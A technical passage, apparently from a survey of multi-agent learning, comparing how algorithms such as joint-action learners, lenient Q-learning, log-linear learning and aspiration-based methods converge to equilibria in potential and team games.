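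The other methods were joint-action learners, independent learners, and better replies with other exploration schedules. The "slow" schedule in the table is t^(−1/3)/8, which explores enough for the values of profiles to converge. The "fast cooling" schedule uses softmax choice with a temperature of 16 × 0.9ᵗ, as in Claus and Boutilier's original experiments.

| Method | Values learned for | Exploration | Share at a pure equilibrium |
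|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive play | Profiles | t^(−1/24)/8 | 83% after 800 plays |
| Better replies with inertia | Profiles | t^(−1/9)/8 | 86% after 800 plays |
| Regret matching | Profiles | Slowly falling | 83% after 800 plays |
| Better replies with inertia | Profiles | Fast cooling | About 96%, with no marked improvement by 2,500 plays |
| Joint-action learners | Profiles | Fast cooling | About 92%, with no marked improvement by 2,500 plays |
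| Independent learners | Own actions | Slow | About 92% after 2,500 plays and 97% after 10,000 |
| Independent learners | Own actions | Fast cooling | Probably below 60%, frozen within 100 plays |

The shares for the three proposed methods include random exploration. Ignoring exploration, the players' intended actions formed an equilibrium in over 96% of runs for adaptive play and better replies, and in 90% for regret matching. After 800 plays, each player using better replies still picked at random in about 6% of rounds, so all three players followed their intended actions only 91% of the time. With adaptive play, they did so 86% of the time. Exploration explains most of the gap between intended and actual play.

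It also complicates the comparison with independent learners. By 10,000 plays, the slow schedule has them exploring in only about 0.6% of rounds. Better replies on the theorem's schedule would still explore in 4.5% of rounds, which limits actual equilibrium play to about 93%. The methods that learn profile values find an equilibrium much sooner, but the independent learners eventually play one more often because they explore less. Their 97% comes from a single small game, and Chapman and colleagues don't prove that these independent learners converge.

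Better replies and joint-action learners also performed nearly as well on the slow schedule as the proposed methods. Chapman and colleagues suggest that, in this game, better replies may need to forget less of their history than the general proof requires. Another explanation, based on the block argument, is that they don't need to forget their starting history at all to reach an equilibrium.

### Why fast cooling freezes play

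With fast cooling, the temperature is 0.08 after 50 plays. The player then chooses an action whose estimate is 2 lower than the other's with a probability of about 3 in 100 billion. If noise caused the low estimate, the player will almost certainly never try the action again and so can't correct the error. Players can therefore get stuck at a profile that is not an equilibrium. Running the methods longer doesn't help, because the players have practically stopped exploring.

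Chapman and colleagues attribute the lowest figure in the experiment, a share below 60%, to "JAL-B", their label for joint-action learners with fast cooling. This is almost certainly a misprint for IAL-B, an independent learner with fast cooling. Just before this, they report about 92% for JAL-B, and the lower figure appears in their discussion of the two independent learners.

The 2011 working paper supports this reading. It uses the same game, noise and cooling schedule. After 1,000 plays, the intended actions of its independent learners did not form an equilibrium in about 50% of runs. This happened in fewer than 3% of runs with adaptive play and about 8% with joint-action learners, both of which learned profile values and reduced exploration slowly.

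Independent learners with a fixed temperature of 0.05 failed in about 20% of runs. Learners can still freeze at a fixed temperature if it is low compared with the noise. At 0.05, a player chooses an action whose estimate is lower by 2 with probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The player is guaranteed to try it again eventually, but no experiment would last long enough to show it.

### Learning only about neighbours

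Learning a value for every joint action quickly becomes impractical as players are added. Wang and Pavel raise this objection to the method of Chapman and colleagues in *A Modified Q-Learning Algorithm for Potential Games*, and add that shrinking step sizes make learning slow. Their alternative, for players who see only their own payoffs, uses constant step sizes and moves each player's mixed strategy part of the way towards the action that currently looks best. This speeds up learning, but the players reach only an approximate equilibrium.

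If the players can see one another's actions, a designer can often use the structure of the game to reduce the number of joint-action values each player must learn. In a network of sensors, for example, a sensor's payoff may depend only on its own action and those of nearby sensors. In *Convergent Learning in Unknown Hypergraphical Games*, Chapman, Leslie and colleagues say that learning a value for every joint action is impossible for realistic problems, so they have each player learn values only for the joint actions of itself and its neighbours.

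Suppose 100 sensors have three actions and four neighbours each. A full table has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, values for each sensor, while a neighbourhood table has 3⁵ = 243. The exploration rate can also fall faster, because only five sensors have to explore at once to visit any entry in a neighbourhood table.

In general, let Jᵢ be the size of the largest neighbourhood among player i and its neighbours. The values converge if player i explores with probability of order t^(−1/Jᵢ). Halving the sensors' exploration probability therefore takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with about 10³⁰ times as many on the schedule for a full table.

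The table shrinks further if a player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate local games and the player can observe each part. Suppose a player with three actions has ten neighbours and plays a separate two-player game with each. It needs ten tables of nine values, or 90 values, instead of one table with 3¹¹ = 177,147. Exploration of order t^(−1/2) is enough, since each local game has only two players. A driver in the road game who saw only their total delay couldn't use this method, even though that delay is a sum of contributions from the other drivers.

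Chapman and colleagues also claim that adaptive play and better replies converge almost surely to a pure equilibrium in these sparse games. For a memory of m, they replace the exponent 1/(mN) with 1/(Jᵢ × ⌈m/2⌉), where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. They state this result without proof, and almost-sure convergence is stronger than the conclusion of their main theorems.

The proof for the full game does not carry over. With 100 sensors, neighbourhoods of five and a memory of 3, each sensor explores with probability of order t^(−1/10). Replacing the whole network's memory takes 300 random choices, so its probability in each block is of order t^(−30), and the sum of these probabilities over all blocks is finite. For better replies with inertia in a generic game, however, the block argument still implies that the probability of equilibrium tends to one, because it requires only that the neighbourhood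 values converge and that exploration dies out.

The 2011 paper tests neighbourhood learning on a simulated network of battery-limited sensors that watch roads. Each sensor chooses a part of the day in which to be active, and can learn how busy each period is only by observing traffic. An event seen by n sensors is worth 1 − θⁿ, where θ is between 0 and 1. Each sensor's reward is the amount it adds to the total value, which makes the total value an exact potential. With θ = 0.5, the first sensor to see an event adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.25.

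Across 50 scenarios with 30 runs each, joint-action learners and standard adaptive play obtained significantly more of the possible value than the two kinds of independent learner. The independent learners improved quickly at first, then levelled off, while the methods with neighbourhood values kept improving. The advantage was modest, with all averages between about 60% and 70% of the optimum.

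## Which equilibrium the learners reach

An improvement path can end at any pure equilibrium, including a poor one. In the three-player test game, each player earns 5 at ULL and only 2 at DRR, but no player at DRR gains by being the only one to switch actions. The methods that learned profile values played ULL more than 80% of the time in the 2013 experiment, but their convergence theorems would also hold if the methods had always ended at DRR.

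### The climbing and penalty games

Claus and Boutilier designed two games to show how learners miss the best equilibrium. In the climbing game, both players receive the payoff shown.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The game has two pure equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B), and both are strict. If both players start by choosing uniformly at random, each learner's estimate for an action approaches the average payoff in that action's row or column.

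| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row's average payoff | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| Column's average payoff | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |

The action needed for the best outcome has a much lower average payoff than C, because the average includes the −30 that a player receives when its partner tries B. Both players therefore move to (C, C), which isn't an equilibrium because Row can raise the payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to B. Column can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. Claus and Boutilier's learners made these moves over 2,500 rounds and stayed at (B, B).

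Moving from (B, B) to (A, A) is difficult because both players must switch. If Column mixes only A and B, Row prefers A only when Column plays it more than 73% of the time. But once both players play A, each still prefers A even if the other explores in half of the rounds.

In the penalty game, two equally good equilibria compete with a safe one.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
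|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Row plays B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row plays C | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner who explores uniformly, A and C each have an expected payoff of (10 + k)/3 and B has 2/3, so B looks best if k is below −8. At k = −100, Claus and Boutilier considered convergence to (B, B) virtually assured. Their learners reached one of the good equilibria more often the closer k was to zero.

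Claus and Boutilier also tried more optimistic exploration for joint-action learners in this game. Rating each action by its value when the partner makes the best matching choice worked poorly, because A and C then look equally good and the players can't tell which one to coordinate on. Weighting that value by the estimated chance that the partner would make that choice led to a good equilibrium every time. Averaging the best-case value with the ordinary expected value did too, and earned higher payoffs during learning. These rules require players to see each other's actions, and Claus and Boutilier offered them as heuristics, without proof.

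### Ignoring some low payoffs

Independent learners can also be optimistic. *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) proposes that a player ignore many low payoffs early on, since a partner's exploration may have caused them. If Row remembers only the highest payoff from each action in the climbing game, it values A at 11, B at 7 and C at 5, which is the right order.

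Their learner keeps a temperature T for each action, starting at 500 and falling by 0.5% each time the player uses that action. A payoff at least as high as the current estimate always updates it. A lower payoff updates it only with probability

0.01 + 2.5^(−2T),

capped at 1. The player therefore ignores about 99% of disappointing payoffs for roughly the first 1,000 uses of an action, but only about half after 1,400 uses. The estimate gradually changes from an optimistic one into an ordinary average.

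In 7,500 rounds of the climbing game, the lenient learners settled on (A, A) in 99.2% of runs. Random payoffs make the problem harder. In one version, every profile has two equally likely payoffs with the same mean as before. (B, B) pays either 14 or 0, so B's highest payoff is better than A's. The lenient learners still reached (A, A) in 93.5% of runs.

Wei and Luke (2016) revised the method in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*. They tuned it and other methods to each game, then compared them in 10,000 runs per game. In their rule, a low payoff updates the estimate with probability 1 − exp(−1/(θT)), where θ controls how long lenience lasts. Distributed Q-learning never lowers an estimate, and hysteretic Q-learning lowers estimates in smaller steps than it raises them.

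| Game | Plain Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 16.6% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Climbing, random payoff at (B, B) only | 18.2% | 28.2% | 74.5% | 99.3% |
| Climbing, random payoffs everywhere | 17.6% | 38.7% | 25.6% | 90.2% |
| Penalty | 99.97% | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |

The figures are the share of runs that ended with the best joint action. Plain Q-learning did well in the penalty game, probably because its tuned settings made the poor equilibrium unstable. It used a constant step size of 0.05 and explored in 35% of rounds. With these settings and a penalty of −10, Row's expected payoff at (B, B) is about 1.5 from B and 0 from A. Noise gives Row's estimate for A a standard deviation of about 0.8, so it can overtake the estimate for B quite often. At (A, A), the expected payoffs differ by about 6.3 and the noise has a standard deviation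 of about 1.1, so players rarely leave.

Lenience has to end at the right time, which depends on how noisy the payoffs are. The best θ was 10 million in the ordinary climbing game but only 10 when all payoffs were random. A player still ignores half of its low payoffs after about 3,900 uses of an action with the first setting, and after about 1,200 with the second. A designer who doesn't know how noisy the payoffs are therefore can't tell which setting to choose.

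The starting estimates also affect which equilibrium the learners reach. If they are higher than any payoff in the game, a lenient player ignores almost everything it observes until lenience fades. Wei and Luke found that the success rate in the climbing game fell quickly once the starting value exceeded 10.

Continued exploration can also undo a good result. In one run with random payoffs, the players preferred (A, A) until about round 2,500, when exploratory mistakes lowered their estimates for A and they moved to (C, C). Wei and Luke reduced this risk by making a player fully greedy once the average temperature of its actions fell below 2.

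Lenience also relies on players having the same payoffs, but in some potential games they don't. Suppose that in the matching game, Row gets a bonus of 5 whenever Column plays A, and Column gets a bonus of 5 whenever Row plays B. As before, these bonuses don't change the potential. But Row's highest payoff is now 6 from A and 5 from B, while Column's is 5 from A and 6 from B. Players who remember only the highest payoff from each action choose (A, B), where both receive nothing.

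### Log-linear learning

Log-linear learning can favour the profile with the highest potential even when the players' payoffs differ. In each round, one player chosen at random revises its action while the others repeat theirs. That player compares the payoffs each of its actions would earn given the others' current actions, then picks one by softmax at temperature τ.

In a game with an exact potential P, the long-run probability of a profile a is proportional to exp(P(a)/τ). To see why, take two profiles a and a′ that differ only in player i's action. With N players, the probability of moving from a to a′ in one round is

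T(a → a′) = (1/N) × exp(uᵢ(a′)/τ) / Σ_c exp(uᵢ(c, a₋ᵢ)/τ),

where c runs over player i's actions. Player i's payoff is P plus a term that its own action doesn't affect. That term cancels, so we can replace uᵢ with P. Writing D for the resulting sum in the denominator, we get

exp(P(a)/τ) × T(a → a′) = exp((P(a) + P(a′))/τ) / (N × D).

The right-hand side stays the same if we swap a and a′, because D depends only on the other players' actions. So if profiles have probabilities proportional to exp(P/τ), play moves from a to a′ as often as from a′ to a, and the probabilities don't change. Players using softmax can reach every profile from every other, so this is the only long-run distribution.

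The test game has a potential of 4 at ULL, 1 at DRR and 0 at the other six profiles. At τ = 1, ULL has probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e + 6), or 86%.

| Temperature | ULL | DRR | Other six profiles together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | 11% | 40% |
| 1 | 86% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Softmax Q-learners may settle near different quantal response equilibria depending on where they start, but these percentages don't depend on the starting profile.

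A lower temperature raises the long-run probability of the best profile but also makes players take longer to reach it. In the climbing game, the long-run probability of (A, A) is 97.3% at τ = 1 and 99.96% at τ = 0.5. Players who start at (B, B) must pass through a profile with a payoff of 0 to reach (A, A), which takes about 3,300 rounds on average at τ = 1 and about 2.8 million at τ = 0.5.

The equilibrium with the highest potential may also not be the one a designer wants. In the stag-hunt game at τ = 0.2, players using log-linear learning choose (B, B) in 99.3% of rounds, although both would earn more at (A, A).

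The rule also requires each player to know what reward its untried actions would have given, which independent learners don't know, and it lets only one player move at a time. If both players in the matching game revise in every round, they match in exactly half of rounds at any temperature, because they are as likely to swap mismatched actions as to repeat matching ones. If only one player revises at a time and τ = 0.2, they match in 99.3% of rounds.

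*Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) proves that when players revise independently, each with a small enough probability, the result is close to the one reached when only one player revises at a time. If three players each revise 1% of the time, more than one player revises in only about 1% of the rounds that have any revision. Marden and Shamma had already studied independent revision in repeated games, including a version in which players use only the payoffs they receive.

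### Logit-Q for teams in changing states

Donmez and colleagues combine log-linear learning with Q-learning for team games, in which all players receive the same payoff. Each player keeps a value for every joint action in every state. At each visit to a state, the players treat its values as the payoffs of a one-shot game and use the log-linear rule to revise the actions they played there last time. They then update the value of the joint action they played, using the payoff they received and an estimate of what the next state is worth under their usual play there.

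The values keep changing, so the one-shot games do too. The proof requires the values to change slowly enough for log-linear play to settle between changes. Steps of 1/n are too large, but steps of about 1/(n ln n) are small enough. The drawback is that old estimates lose weight very slowly. After a million updates of a value, the estimate from the thousandth still has a weight of about one half.

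The theorem guarantees that, with probability one, the learned values end up within some error e of the team's best possible values. The players' estimated joint policy then falls short of the best value by at most

e × (1 + γ) / (γ(1 − γ)).

When payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, total value is at most 10, and an error of 0.01 in the values allows a loss of up to 0.21. The players must see the state and one another's actions, and every deterministic joint policy must keep returning them to every state. The result extends to some games where the players' payoffs differ, if the payoffs in each state have a potential and only one player affects the next state.

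An earlier version, *Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (2022), also reaches the team optimum, but its players must follow a shared schedule of episodes and hold their values fixed during each one. The later version does not require this schedule.

### Aspirations for independent learners

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* achieves team-optimal play without letting players see each other's actions. It keeps the long phases of fixed policies from Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm but changes what happens at the end of a phase. Each player does the following:

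1. It adds up its estimated values for its baseline policy over all states to get a score.
2. It compares the score with its best score from a limited number of recent phases, allowing a small tolerance.
3. If the score is good enough, the player switches to a random policy with a small probability σ, and otherwise makes a best reply with inertia.
4. If the score is too low, the player switches to a random policy with a larger probability κ, and otherwise may use any fixed updating rule.

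In the climbing game, suppose both players remember a score of 11 from (A, A) but are now at (B, B), where they score only 7. Both are dissatisfied, so they are likely to try random actions at the same time. They reach (A, A) with probability about 1/9 per phase if κ is close to 1, and then rarely leave.

For n players with m policies each, suppose that everybody could tell whether the current joint policy was optimal. The long-run share of phases away from the optimum would then be at most

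nσ / (nσ + (κ/m)ⁿ).

With κ close to 1, the two players in the climbing game would need a σ of about 0.003 to keep this share below 5%. Ten players with two actions each would need a σ of about 0.000005, because random search must find the best of 1,024 action profiles.

Real players know only their own scores, so they must also remember a good score long enough to use it. If neither remembers (A, A), they may be content at (B, B) until both experiment in the same phase. Remembering the best score forever would avoid this, but noise could then make the remembered score too high, as in safe experimentation. The proof therefore uses a finite memory, which must last about 22 million phases for a 90% guarantee in the climbing game with these settings.

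Much shorter memories worked in the paper's simulation. Two players faced a low-cost and a high-cost state. In the high-cost state, they could either incur a cost of 10 and probably stay there or incur a cost of 13 and probably leave. The game had one optimal joint policy and three worse deterministic equilibria. With memories of 30 or 50 phases and σ = 0.001, the players used the optimal policy in more than 90% of phases.

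The theorem requires a common interest game, in which some set of joint policies is best for every player and strictly better than all the rest, so it doesn't cover all potential games. The test game qualifies because every player likes ULL best. The stag-hunt game, in which this algorithm favours (A, A) and log-linear learning favours (B, B), also qualifies. The road game doesn't, because each driver would most like to have a road alone. The theorem also requires synchronised phases, small enough tolerances and exploration rates, and the same reachability condition as in the original phase algorithm. If the game is also weakly acyclic and dissatisfied players use best replies with inertia when they aren't experimenting, small enough κ and σ still lead to optimal play with high probability.

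These guarantees concern the probability that the learners play optimally at late times, and do not ensure that they settle permanently. A variant with fixed targets does settle with probability one, but the designer must know a target that every player meets at the optimum and misses everywhere else. In the climbing game, a target of 9 would work. The phases must also grow long enough, and the probabilities with which satisfied players experiment must have a finite sum.

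### Aspiration-based learning with noisy payoffs

Chasparis uses aspirations without phases or tables of values. Each player stores a mixed strategy and an aspiration level, which is a slowly moving average of its payoffs. It usually draws its action from the strategy, but with a small probability λ it picks one uniformly. It then raises the probability of the action it played by

step × (1 − current probability) × φ

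and scales down the others. If the payoff u is at least the aspiration level ρ, φ equals u. Otherwise φ is u + c(u − ρ), or a small positive number h if that is larger. The constant c sets how strongly disappointment weakens the reinforcement.

Suppose a player has two equally likely actions, an aspiration level of 5, a step of 0.01, c = 2 and h = 0.1. A payoff of 5 raises the probability of the action just played from 0.5 to 0.525. A payoff of 2 raises it only to 0.5005, so the player has more time to try the other action before settling on the weaker one.

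The convergence result concerns stochastically stable states, which keep a positive share of the long-run probability as random trials become rare. Chasparis first reduces the learning process, with its continuous strategies and aspiration levels, to a Markov chain with finitely many states. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) then identifies the stable states in weakly acyclic games. These states solve an optimisation problem that depends on the transitions between action profiles. Its objective is neither the potential nor the players' total payoff, so the result does not guarantee the best equilibrium in general.

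The theory allows only bounded noise in each payoff, which excludes normally distributed noise. Measured payoffs must also be positive. In the climbing game, a designer could add 40 to every payoff, which would keep measured payoffs positive as long as the noise stayed below 10 in either direction. The best replies would stay the same, but the payoffs at the two equilibria would rise from 11 and 7 to 51 and 47. Because a satisfactory payoff reinforces an action in proportion to its size, the better equilibrium would then reinforce its actions only about 9% more strongly than the worse one, instead of 57%.
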